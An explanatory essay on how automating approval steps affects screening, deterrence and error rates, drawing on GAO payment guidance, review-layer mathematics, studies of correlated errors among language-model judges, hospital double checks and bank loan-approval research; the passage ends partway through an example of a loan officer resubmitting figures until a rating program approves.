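# How Automating Approval Steps Changes Escalation, Consensus and Safety Margins in Organisations

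## What an approval step does and how it can be automated

An approval step holds an action until a person, a group or a program permits it. Organisations require approval for payments, loans, benefit decisions, medical treatments and changes to software. Software can now do some or all of the work at many of these steps. What an organisation gains or loses by automating a step depends on the purposes the step served, which often include some that nobody wrote down.

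Suppose a supplier delivers forty office chairs to a US federal agency and invoices it for $8,000, at $200 a chair. Two people must agree before the agency pays. The first works in the unit that ordered the chairs and confirms that they arrived and match the order. The second is a certifying officer, who can tell the Treasury to pay and is responsible for ensuring that the payment is legal, accurate and covered by the budget. *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how this worked with paper documents. The certifying officer's staff compared the order, the receiving report and the invoice, checking item, quantity, quality and price. If the unit had rejected two chairs with broken legs, the staff would reduce the bill to $7,600 and send it to the officer to sign.

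### The jobs of an approval step

An approval step most obviously screens out bad requests, such as a bill with no matching order. It can also supply missing facts, as it did with the broken chairs. The invoice looked correct, and nobody in the finance office could have known about the legs until the step required someone in the receiving unit to record the problem.

Screening depends on those facts, as a case in the GAO guide shows. One agency wanted to let its travellers enter a single total for all expenses of $75 or less. GAO objected that a traveller might copy a taxi fare of $17.99 as $71.99. The supervisor and the certifying officer would still sign the form, but GAO pointed out that neither would see a separate taxi figure that might look odd.

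An approval step can deter people from submitting improper requests. A supplier that expects somebody to count the chairs has less reason to bill for chairs it never sent. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the 2025 revision of the rulebook for US agencies, treats a higher chance of detection and prosecution as a deterrent to fraud. It also tells managers to divide authorising, recording, reviewing and handling assets among different people, so that an employee who wants to pay a fake supplier needs an accomplice. According to DORA, a research programme on software delivery, this separation of duties is also one reason for change boards, the committees that approve changes to running software. Deterrence is hard to measure because a log of refused requests doesn't include those that people were deterred from submitting.

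Approval also delays payment of the bill. The delay can be useful because it leaves time to reconsider or for new information to arrive, but it is usually counted only as a cost because an agency that waits too long forfeits discounts and owes late fees. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call slowing a process in this way a friction role in *Humans in the Loop*, a law article on why rules put people into automated decisions. They imagine a financial regulator that requires a human signature on every stock trade solely to slow high-speed trading.

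The last two functions of an approval step are to give someone the power to refuse and to record who is responsible. The certifying officer's approval does both. The law can make the officer personally repay an improper payment, which is a good reason to refuse an impatient superior. The statute, available on govinfo, allows the head of GAO to lift that liability if, for instance, the officer relied on official records and could not have found the mistake with reasonable diligence. Elsewhere, a person can be blamed for a decision without having any real ability to change it. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone in that position.

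Their article lists nine roles for a person in an automated decision, and several have little to do with accuracy. Some people are there to protect jobs, or out of respect for the dignity of whoever the decision affects. Others are there to show that somebody has done something about the risk. According to the article, lawmakers rarely say which role they intend, so nobody can tell whether the person is performing it. Approval steps inside organisations have the same problem. Managers may scrap a step that deters fraud because they count only the errors it catches, or keep one that catches and deters nothing because requiring a signature makes the process look safe.

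### Degrees of automation

Software can take over a little of this work or all of it.

| Degree | Screening | Deterrence | Missing information | Wait | Power to refuse | Record of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software sorts the queue | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, longer for low-ranked cases | Kept | Kept |
| Software recommends, a person confirms | Kept if the person really checks | Mostly kept | Kept if the person looks beyond the recommendation | Shorter | Kept, at least formally | Kept |
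| Software approves below a threshold | By program below, by person above | Weaker below | Above only | Above only | Above only | Below, whoever owns the rule |
| Software approves everything, people audit a sample | Only what the program checks | Through the risk of a later audit | Afterwards, for sampled cases | Lost | Lost; recovery may be possible | Whoever owns the rule |
| The organisation abolishes the step | Lost | Only from penalties elsewhere | Lost | Lost | Lost | The requester alone |

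Of the ways to automate an approval step, sorting changes it the least. A program scores every request and lists the most likely problems first, but a person still decides each one. The same score can also be used to approve requests automatically, but Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, argues that this requires different evidence. A fraud score can rank payments well even when the organisation has too few recent, checked cases to justify approving the low-scoring ones without review.

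When software recommends and a person confirms, all six jobs survive on paper. In practice the person may accept the suggestion without much of a look, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. The program then does the screening while the person's name goes on the record. (Permission prompts from AI agents carry a similar risk: Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant approval can turn into habit.)

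A threshold is a score or an amount above which a case goes to a person instead of being approved automatically. Fraud desks may use two. With a fraud score S between 0 and 1, Deng writes the rule like this:

- approve if S ≤ λ_L
- send to a reviewer if λ_L < S < λ_H
- block if S ≥ λ_H

Only cases in the middle band still receive human judgement. Below that band, the program checks only what its programmers thought to include. In the travel-claim systems that GAO reviewed, the program could compare each claim with files of authorised trips and city spending limits. GAO accepted those designs, though it noted that such checks cannot show whether a traveller has proper documents and cannot fully replace a human reviewer.

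One large advantage of a program is that it can check every case. GAO expected in 2000 that once receiving reports became electronic, software would match all orders, receipts and invoices, including the small ones that people had only been sampling. The matching would still depend on someone in the receiving unit entering the broken legs.

#### Approving first and auditing later

An audit sample is a random selection of automated decisions that people check afterwards. US agencies developed this practice in stages, long before machine learning. In the 1960s they began to examine a random sample of small invoices instead of all of them. In the 1980s they adopted "fast pay" on a larger scale, paying invoices before confirming delivery.

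GAO's *GSA Modified Proposal for Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices* (1989) describes a plan that combines a threshold with a random sample. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, would estimate each month's utility costs from past bills. It would audit every invoice more than 15% above the estimate and a random 3% of the other paid invoices. If 100 out of 1,000 invoices exceeded the threshold, staff would audit those 100 and 27 of the remaining 900.

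A 3% sample is unlikely to catch any single error. Suppose a utility overcharges one account by 10% every month, which stays under the threshold. If each month's draw is independent, the chance that the sample includes that account at least once in a year is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. The plan, to which GAO had no objection, partly compensated for this by having staff respond to a discovered error by going back through the account's earlier bills, reviewing it annually for five years, and recovering the money from future bills.

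That last provision matters because a late check is most useful when the organisation can still undo the mistake. Fast pay was similarly limited to invoices of up to $25,000 from suppliers with a good record who had agreed to replace faulty goods. Even so, inspectors at one agency found that 10% of the invoices paid this way over five months had incorrect or missing supporting documents, and GAO advised against switching to sample checks if management considered that rate too high.

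GAO's guide also gives a test for when sampling saves money:

cost of examining the sample + expected losses on unexamined invoices < cost of examining every invoice

The test is useful, but it can err in both directions. It overstates the harm from sampling by counting every error on unexamined invoices, even though human examiners would have missed some of them. It can also understate the harm, because a forecast based on past error rates leaves out any loss of deterrence once suppliers learn that nobody looks at most of their bills.

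The rules on responsibility also have to change, because an officer who could lose money over a bad payment will be reluctant to sign for invoices nobody has read. Under the statute that permits sampling, also on govinfo, an officer who follows the procedure in good faith is not liable for payments that escaped the audit. That protection is limited, as the Defense Department's payment service found in 2003, when GAO refused to let it sample invoices above the $2,500 ceiling then in force because it had not justified its projected savings of about $4.2 million a year. Without GAO's approval, the service's certifying officers would have risked personal liability.

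Audits also use up some of the labour that automation is meant to save. Deng tested a method that automates a group of cases only when random audits support it. On one public fraud dataset, with simulated audits and assuming no change in fraud patterns, the method automated 84.4% of cases. Review work still came to 24.1% of cases, because people had to audit some of the automated cases as well as decide the remaining 15.6%. On another dataset, the method automated 81.3% of cases and review work came to 43.1%. Audits describe cases whose outcome is already known, and Deng proves that they cannot guarantee the safety of today's approvals without some assumption about how quickly risk changes.

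#### Abolishing the step

Two agencies asked GAO whether they could stop requiring supervisors to approve travel claims. GAO found that the supervisor's signature had served two purposes. It indicated that the amounts were reasonable, which the program could now check against its files. It also confirmed that the employee had taken the trip, which nothing in the new design did before payment. GAO suggested matching claims against hotel charges on the employee's official charge card and asking for receipts when there was no match. It did not object to dropping the signature if a check like this was in place.

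Michigan's unemployment agency removed people from its fraud decisions with far less care. Its MIDAS program flagged benefit claimants for fraud, sent them questionnaires, charged those it classified as guilty and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these findings wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The error rate was therefore high even with human review. The two sets of cases may also have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of what reviewers added.

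### Errors, rates and a running example

An approval step can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets through a harmful or wrong request, such as a request to pay for chairs that never arrived. A false rejection refuses a sound request, such as an honest supplier's correct bill. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Crootof and colleagues give the example of skin photographs, where a test that flags more of the cancers will typically also flag more harmless spots.

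The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that a reviewer or program stops. It is easily confused with the approval rate, the share of all requests that a step lets through, which most organisations can read directly from their systems. An approval rate of 98% on 100 invoices could mean that a reviewer stopped the only two bad ones, or that the reviewer refused two good ones and approved every bad one. Deng's limit for automatic approval uses a third measure, the share of approved cases that turn out to be fraudulent. That share can be tiny even when the catch rate is poor, because fraud is rare.

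Escalation means passing a case to someone with more knowledge or authority before anyone decides it, as when a payments clerk takes a puzzling invoice to the contract manager. A safety margin is the spare time, capacity or independent checking that can keep an error from causing serious harm. For the chairs, it includes the second signature, the days before the payment goes out, and the chance of a refund afterwards from a supplier who wants more orders.

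Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 requests a month, of which 200 are harmful, meaning that approving them would cause a loss, and 9,800 are sound. Each human reviewer catches 70% of the harmful requests and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. These figures are illustrative. A real organisation would seldom know its own so exactly, because an undiscovered false approval looks just like a correct one. The figures also don't specify whether a second reviewer would tend to miss the same harmful requests as the first.

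## How layers of review filter errors, and what replacing a layer does

If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, 18 of the 200 harmful requests that arrive each month get through, because the first reviewer misses 60 and the second misses 30% of those. Of the 9,800 sound requests, the first reviewer refuses 490 and the second refuses 5% of the other 9,310, for a total of about 956. The second reviewer therefore stops 42 more harmful requests a month and blocks about 466 more sound ones.

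### Second hurdles, second chances and committees

The organisation could arrange the same two people differently. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two arrangements. In what they call a hierarchy, the second reviewer sees only the requests that the first approved, and both must agree. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve a request alone, so a request that the first refuses gets another try with the second. If each reviewer approves a request with probability p, independently of the others, then n reviewers approve it with probability

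- pⁿ if all of them must agree
- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if any one of them may approve it

In the running example, p is 0.95 for a sound request and 0.30 for a harmful one. Sah's *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991) describes the choice as between a second hurdle and a second chance. A second hurdle makes every request less likely to pass and a second chance makes it more likely, so either way, adding a second reviewer reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

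Larger groups have more options. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, consider a committee of n members that approves a request if at least k of them do:

probability of approval = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. Setting k = n gives the hierarchy's rule, and k = 1 gives the polyarchy's. For the running example, the formula gives these monthly figures:

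| Who must approve | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 60 | 490 |
| Both of two | 18 | 956 |
| Either of two | 102 | 25 |
| All of three | 5 | 1,398 |
| Any two of three | 43 | 71 |
| Any one of three | 131 | 1 |

Requiring two approvals out of three leads to fewer wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful rejections than using a single reviewer, but three people have to read every request. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if reviews cost nothing, an organisation could easily make perfect decisions. If reviewers' errors were independent, it would only have to keep adding reviewers.

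#### How many approvals to require

The best rule depends on how likely a request is to be sound given the reviewers' votes. In the example, the odds that a request is sound start at 49 to 1. Each approval multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.05/0.70, or 1/14. If two reviewers split, the odds are about 11 to 1. The organisation should therefore approve split requests unless a harmful request would do more than 11 times as much harm as a sound one would do good, in which case it should require both reviewers to approve.

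If two of three reviewers approve a request and one refuses it, the odds that the request is sound are about 35 to 1. An organisation that loses 20 times as much on a harmful request as it gains on a sound one should therefore require both reviewers to approve when there are two, but accept two approvals when there are three.

Sah gives a general formula. Let β be the expected loss from harmful requests divided by the expected gain from sound ones, if the organisation approved everything. Let t be the factor for an approval (3.2 here) and r the factor for a refusal (1/14 here). Then

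K = (ln β − n ln r) / ln(t / r)

and the best k is the next whole number above K, within the limits of 0 and n. For three reviewers and a loss of 20 times the gain, β is 20/49 and K is about 1.85, so k is 2. A worse mix of requests raises β and calls for more approvals. A simple majority is best when β is 1 and reviewers are as likely to refuse a sound request as to approve a harmful one.

The best k can also be zero, which means approving everything unread. A single reviewer in the example stops 140 harmful requests and refuses 490 sound ones. Unless a harmful request costs at least 3.5 times what a sound one is worth, the organisation would do better without the reviewer, even before it counts the reviewer's wages. (This treats a refused request as lost. If the requester can correct the form and try again, a false rejection costs less.)

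The arrangements also differ in labour and delay. In the two-person hierarchy, the second reviewer reads the 9,370 requests that the first approved, while in the polyarchy the second reads only the 630 that the first refused. Committee members can all read a request at the same time, but in a hierarchy every successful request must pass through the levels one after another.

These models omit anything that discussion might add to a vote, because committee members pass on only a yes or a no. They also assume that reviewers err independently and work equally hard however many colleagues they have, but both assumptions often fail.

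### Replacing the second reviewer with a program

Suppose a program replaces the second reviewer, catching 90% of harmful requests and refusing 2% of sound ones. If its misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, it stops 54 of the 60 harmful requests that reach it, so 6 get through instead of 18. The number of sound requests refused falls from 956 to about 676. The organisation also saves the second reviewer's salary.

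The result is different if the program misses only requests that the first reviewer also misses. It still misses 20 of the 200, but all 20 are among the 60 that the reviewer misses, so they all get through. The program alone would also let 20 through, and it would refuse only 196 sound requests. The human reviewer catches nothing the program misses and, if the two err independently on sound requests, adds about 480 false rejections.

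Testing the program alone would give the same 90% in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the organisation has to run both layers on the same requests, with neither given the other's answer, and then find out which requests were harmful.

Most real pairs will lie somewhere between these extremes. If two layers miss harmful requests at rates m₁ and m₂, and the correlation between their misses is φ (0 if the misses are unrelated, 1 if the two always miss together), then

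probability that both miss = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Two human reviewers let through 18 + 42φ harmful requests a month, where φ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. A human reviewer and the program let through about 6 + 27.5φ, and their φ cannot exceed roughly 0.51 because the program misses fewer cases than the person does. At most, then, the human and the program let through about 20 harmful requests a month, and two humans let through as many if their misses have a correlation of just 0.05. Anyone who uses the figure of 18 to argue for keeping the second person needs evidence that the two people err independently.

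An organisation that already has the program can add a person to read the 9,624 requests it passes. If the person's errors are unrelated to the program's, the person will stop 14 harmful requests and refuse about 480 sound ones. This is worth doing only if a harmful request costs more than 34 times what a sound one is worth, again before wages. The extra review probably isn't worthwhile for a small office purchase, but it could easily be for a large wire transfer.

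### Why layers miss the same cases

Reviewers often miss the same case because they see the same information, like the two officials who would have seen only a total on GAO's travel claims. A good forgery may fool anyone who sees only the invoice. Software that learns from past approvals can also miss what people missed, because harmful requests that reviewers approved and nobody later discovered will appear in its training data as sound ones. If an organisation uses one model with the same instructions at every layer, the later layers will mostly repeat the first layer's decisions.

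Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted as correct whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

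effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models (k = 9) with an average error correlation of φ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Errors were almost as closely correlated between models from different families as between models from the same family. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

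A second model can still be useful at that level of correlation. Suppose two models each catch 90% of the 200 harmful requests and their misses have a correlation of 0.39. Together they would miss about 9 requests, compared with 2 if their misses were independent and 20 if one model worked alone.

Kohli also estimated that panels of human annotators were about twice as independent as the models and equivalent to four to six separate votes. That comparison favours people, because the same annotators had also supplied the answers treated as correct.

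Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, covered many more models. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In a larger set of 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guesses. This measure has limited use for a decision to approve or refuse, because two reviewers who are both wrong necessarily agree.

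Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to an approval step. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their ratings were compared with a human's. The models' differences from the human ratings correlated with one another at roughly 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because one odd rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. In all three datasets, more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second good model may therefore catch a smaller share of those that remain.

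*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (autumn 2026) supports the same conclusion. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. Correlated errors may not explain all of that shortfall, since the vote weighted weak and strong models equally.

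Changing the type of software may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge, at marking work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and cascades combining the two kinds of judge gained little. Possible causes include over-literal reading, similar training and disagreement among the human raters who set the standard, but the data could not separate them.

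Choosing models for their differences has had at most a small effect on how often they agree on a wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 most diverse groups of models with equally capable groups. The diverse groups scored 0.040 lower on a chance-corrected measure of agreement on wrong answers, but the margin of error included zero.

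All these studies gave every model the same question and the same text. They did not test approval steps that give the second layer different evidence, such as the hotel charges that GAO suggested matching with travel claims.

### When every organisation uses the same program

Where any one of several reviewers may approve, another reviewer can correct a wrong refusal, unless their errors are correlated. A bank that wrongly refuses a sound borrower does limited damage if the next bank assesses the borrower independently. If both banks use the same credit model, the second bank will refuse the borrower too.

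Kim and colleagues simulated this with job applications. Each employer interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 employers rank at random, an applicant has a 0.75²⁰ chance, or about 0.3%, of getting no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That figure includes more than errors, because the employers all had the same job description and even perfect judges would have agreed to pass over the weakest applicants.

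"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove for a simple hiring market that this can lower the quality of decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both firms share.

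If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas if both use people, the second firm has a fresh ranking and its favourite may still be available. The proof requires that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its runner-up. It also requires that a firm does better when the rival ahead of it chooses less accurately. Under those conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though they would make better hires on average if both used people.

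The theorem doesn't cover every better algorithm, since one that ranked the candidates almost perfectly would give the two firms the two best people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market with shared advice, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem also depends on firms competing for a limited pool. A lender that approves each sound application on its merits faces less of that competition, so for lending the lost second chance is probably the greater worry.

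### When people share a mistake

People in successive layers of review can all make the same mistake, just as programs can. On 11 August 2020, Citibank, which handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders interest. It also sent them the outstanding principal of about $894 million, three years before the loan was due.

The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the appeal ruling in the lawsuit that followed, describes how this happened. In Citibank's loan software, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. Citibank required a "maker" to enter the transaction, a "checker" to verify it and a senior manager to give final approval. By default, the software would send the principal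 out of the bank. Overriding the default required entries in three fields, but the maker filled in only one. The checker and the manager approved the transaction because they also believed that one was enough.

Three approvers gave no more protection against this error than one would have. A fourth with the same understanding of the software would probably have approved the payment too. Someone who knew nothing about the fields could have caught the mistake by comparing the payment with the money Revlon had sent that afternoon, which covered only the interest.

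Citibank noticed the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Some lenders' managers refused to return about $500 million, and a trial court let them keep it. An appeals court vacated that judgment in September 2022, and Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

### When more reviewers means less effort

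Extra reviewers can also change how carefully each one works. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks might make the sites less secure for three reasons: a single fault can defeat all the guards at once (a common-mode error), guards may slack off because they count on each other, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system to which managers kept adding guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. A simulation can show only that such a system could backfire, not how often real guards slack off.

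In the running example, if each of two reviewers relaxes because the other is there, and their catch rates fall from 70% to 45%, together they let through about 60 harmful requests, the same number as one careful reviewer would alone. If each still refuses 5% of sound requests, the number of false rejections stays at 956.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The second nurse therefore reduced errors by 29%, or one error for roughly every 1,160 double checks, and the researchers doubted that this mattered clinically. An independent second reviewer like the one in the running example would have removed 70% of the errors.

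Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cite a 2020 systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors or harm. The review identified only three good-quality studies. One found a significant association between double checks and fewer errors, another found no such association, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks.

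These weak results might mean that a second nurse adds little, or that hospitals seldom get a real second check. Zhao and colleagues give good reasons to suspect the latter. Observational studies found that nurses double-checked between about half and nearly all of the doses that required it. Some checks were "primed", meaning that the second nurse merely confirmed what the first had said. Each nurse may also rely on the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one, but a signature in the record doesn't reveal any of these problems.

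Comparisons between wards or prescriptions are also hard to interpret because hospitals don't assign double checks at random. In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, double checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of a missed dose, but the prescriptions that received a second check may have differed from the rest. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those with no second check when preparing drugs did not report frequent errors significantly more often than those that checked every drug, although the estimate was very imprecise. Units that checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors. If the only effect of double checks were to remove errors, the units without any should have reported frequent errors most often. Some units may have introduced checks because they had more errors, and units that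 look harder may find more to report.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals reserve mandatory double checks for higher-risk situations and provide enough staff to do them independently. To check a dose calculation independently, the second nurse would work from the original prescription before seeing the first nurse's answer.

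## How people change what they submit when the approver changes

The running example assumes that 200 harmful requests arrive every month no matter who reads them. In practice, people submit different requests, and prepare them differently, depending on who or what will decide. A doubtful request is worth submitting if

chance of approval × gain from approval > cost of preparing the request + expected penalty

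Suppose a loan officer would earn a €100 bonus if a doubtful mortgage were approved, and the paperwork takes €40 worth of effort. If there is no penalty for a refused application, the officer will submit it only if its chance of approval is above 40%. A reviewer who would refuse 70% of such applications therefore deters the officer from submitting it.

Researchers have been able to measure the effects of approval steps in banking because banks record who approved each loan and whether the borrower repaid it.

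### A second approver with opposite incentives

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank rewarded its loan officers for lending more. Its risk managers earned a fixed salary and took the blame if too many borrowers defaulted. The risk managers worked in a single city, never spoke to borrowers, and decided from electronic copies of the documents, usually within a day or two.

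The loan officer entered the customer's details, and software calculated a credit rating (1 was the best) and the loan as a share of the home's value. Loan officers could approve applications with safer combinations of the two on their own. The riskier 11% also needed a risk manager's approval.

Of the loans that risk managers approved, 3.18% defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81% of the loans that officers approved alone. Risk managers handled riskier applications, so these rates don't show whether their review reduced defaults. A rule change in May 2009 let Berg compare similar loans. Until then, risk managers had seen only loans for more than the home's full value. The bank then began sending them poorly rated applications for somewhat smaller loans as well. The table shows two-year default rates on loans for 90% to 100% of the home's value.

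| Rating | Who approved | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loan officer alone throughout | 9.36% | 4.36% |
| 6 | Loan officer alone, then also a risk manager | 14.15% | 2.54% |

A difference-in-differences design compares the change in a group affected by a new rule with the change in an unaffected group. The approver didn't change for loans rated 5, but their default rate still fell by 53%, perhaps because the economy improved. If the default rate on loans rated 6 had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been about 6.6%. The actual rate was 61% lower than that. Berg estimates that the odds of default fell by about 60% across all the ratings and loan sizes that the rule affected.

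This design assumes that, without the change, the two groups' default rates would have kept moving in parallel, as they had before. The drop came abruptly in May 2009, so a gradual economic recovery is unlikely to explain it.

A regression discontinuity design compares cases just on either side of a cut-off, which should otherwise be similar. Loans rated 6 defaulted more often than loans rated 5 before May 2009, but less often afterwards. After allowing for the usual rise in defaults as ratings get worse, Berg estimates that involving a risk manager cut the odds of default by 66%.

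Loan officers could have distorted this second comparison by adjusting the figures to keep an application away from the risk managers. Berg corrected for this using a record of the figures they first entered. After the correction, the estimated fall in the default rate was still 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 before, though the corrected estimate is less certain.

The step reduces defaults, but its value also depends on what the bank would have earned on the loans it refused. Berg roughly calculates that those loans would have lost money. His figures imply that 10% to 15% of them would have defaulted within two years. Even at 10%, with the bank recovering about 69% of each defaulted loan, losses would be about 1.5% a year, compared with a profit margin of about 1%.

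#### Why defaults fell

Berg attributes this to the two approvers wanting different things. A loan officer has reason to overlook the cost of repairing an old house, which a risk manager has reason to ask about. In one of his examples, a risk manager refused an applicant whose rental income appeared twice on the form. In another, a couple on fixed-term contracts had no savings to put towards a €500,000 loan. The risk manager asked for their CVs, saw excellent degrees and internships, and approved the loan.

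Defaults fell, although other theories predicted a worse result. Statistical models often outperform experts, so adding a person's judgement to a score could have made decisions worse. Loan officers might also have tried less hard once somebody was checking on them. If either effect was present, something else outweighed it.

Berg tested whether the risk managers made a difference because they were more experienced. If so, they should have affected the decisions of inexperienced loan officers most, but he found no such pattern. He also found no sign that they helped more with existing customers, whom loan officers might have been reluctant to disappoint. These tests are fairly weak because the estimates are imprecise and a loan officer's experience is only an indirect guide to what a risk manager knows.

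It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from refusals and how much from deterrence. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against making someone a saint. Candidates rarely failed, he wrote, because the advocate's presence was enough to enforce appropriate behaviour. The bank's risk managers likewise approved about 80% of the applications they saw. Each loan officer always dealt with the same risk manager, so an officer who sent in weak cases risked losing that manager's trust.

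Some arithmetic supports this reading. If refusing 20% of applications had halved the default rate from 5% to 2.5% without any deterrence, the refused applications must have included three out of every five future defaulters. Identifying that many would be impressive for people working from the same documents as the loan officers, but it is not impossible, and Berg's data do not separate the effect of refusals from that of deterrence.

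Evidence from another bank isolates deterrence better, because nobody there had to approve anything. The bank routinely moved its loan officers to different borrowers. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, found that officers who expected a successor to take over wrote more accurate reports, with more bad news about the borrower. The prospect of a successor deters officers only if the successor can tell who was at fault. According to *Costs of Job Rotation*, officers can shirk when information is too vague to verify, because the bank cannot tell whether to blame them or their successors.

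#### When a second approver encourages exaggeration

A second approver can also make the first one less candid. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Loan officers proposed higher ratings when a credit officer had to approve them, equivalent to raising about one rating in five by a notch. Credit officers expected this and reversed about one in eight of the inflated notches.

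Second approvers mostly corrected cases where the loan officer had openly overridden the calculated rating. They rarely corrected inflated answers to questions such as how good the firm's management was, and experienced loan officers learned to exaggerate those answers instead. Overall, the second approver did not make the ratings more informative.

The comparison was mostly between banks, which may have differed in other ways. The result may also differ from Berg's because a risk manager can check a mortgage applicant's income against a document, whereas a credit officer who has never met a firm's managers has little basis for disputing a claim that they are above average.

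### What an approval rate leaves out

An approval rate, whether 80% or even 99%, is a poor measure of how useful an approval step is, because it doesn't show what share of bad requests the step catches or account for the requests people decided not to submit.

Suppose that the 200 harmful requests a month in the running example would become 400 if nobody reviewed them. A single reviewer lets 60 through. Without the reviewer, all 400 would be approved, so the reviewer prevents 340 harmful approvals, not just the 140 they refuse. They still refuse 490 sound requests. The reviewer is therefore worth having if approving a harmful request does at least 1.4 times as much harm as approving a sound one does good, down from the 3.5 times calculated earlier.

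Deterrence can also keep away sound requests. At Berg's bank, 43% of the applications that a loan officer could approve alone became loans. Refusing a fifth of them would reduce that to about 34%, but only 28% of the applications that needed a risk manager became loans. Officers may have dropped some weak cases, or good customers may have gone to a faster bank. (Riskier applicants may also just be more likely to drop out.)

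A high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether a review step is useful, because the rate would be much the same whether the reviewer deters people from submitting weak requests or signs everything out of habit. To find out, the organisation has to change the rule for some requests and compare what happens afterwards, as the mortgage bank did unintentionally.

### Trying again until the score passes

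If people behave better because someone with different incentives will read their work, they may behave worse when the only reader is a program. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) studies a large European bank that decided on consumer loans by a program's rating alone. Loan officers entered the customer's details, and the program returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. Nobody could override a refusal, but officers could change the details and ask for a new rating as often as they liked.

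The loan officers had a financial incentive to do this. Their bonus could reach 25% of salary and depended on how much they lent, not on whether borrowers repaid. The fee for getting a loan approved was about 20 times what an officer gained by improving a loan's rating by one notch.

For example, on 4 May 2009, when a loan needed a rating of 11 or better, an officer entered an application at 4:03 pm for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000. The rating was 12, so the program refused it. The officer raised the customer's recorded monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, which made no difference, and then cut the recorded debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then tried €19,000, got a 12 again, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan at 4:16.

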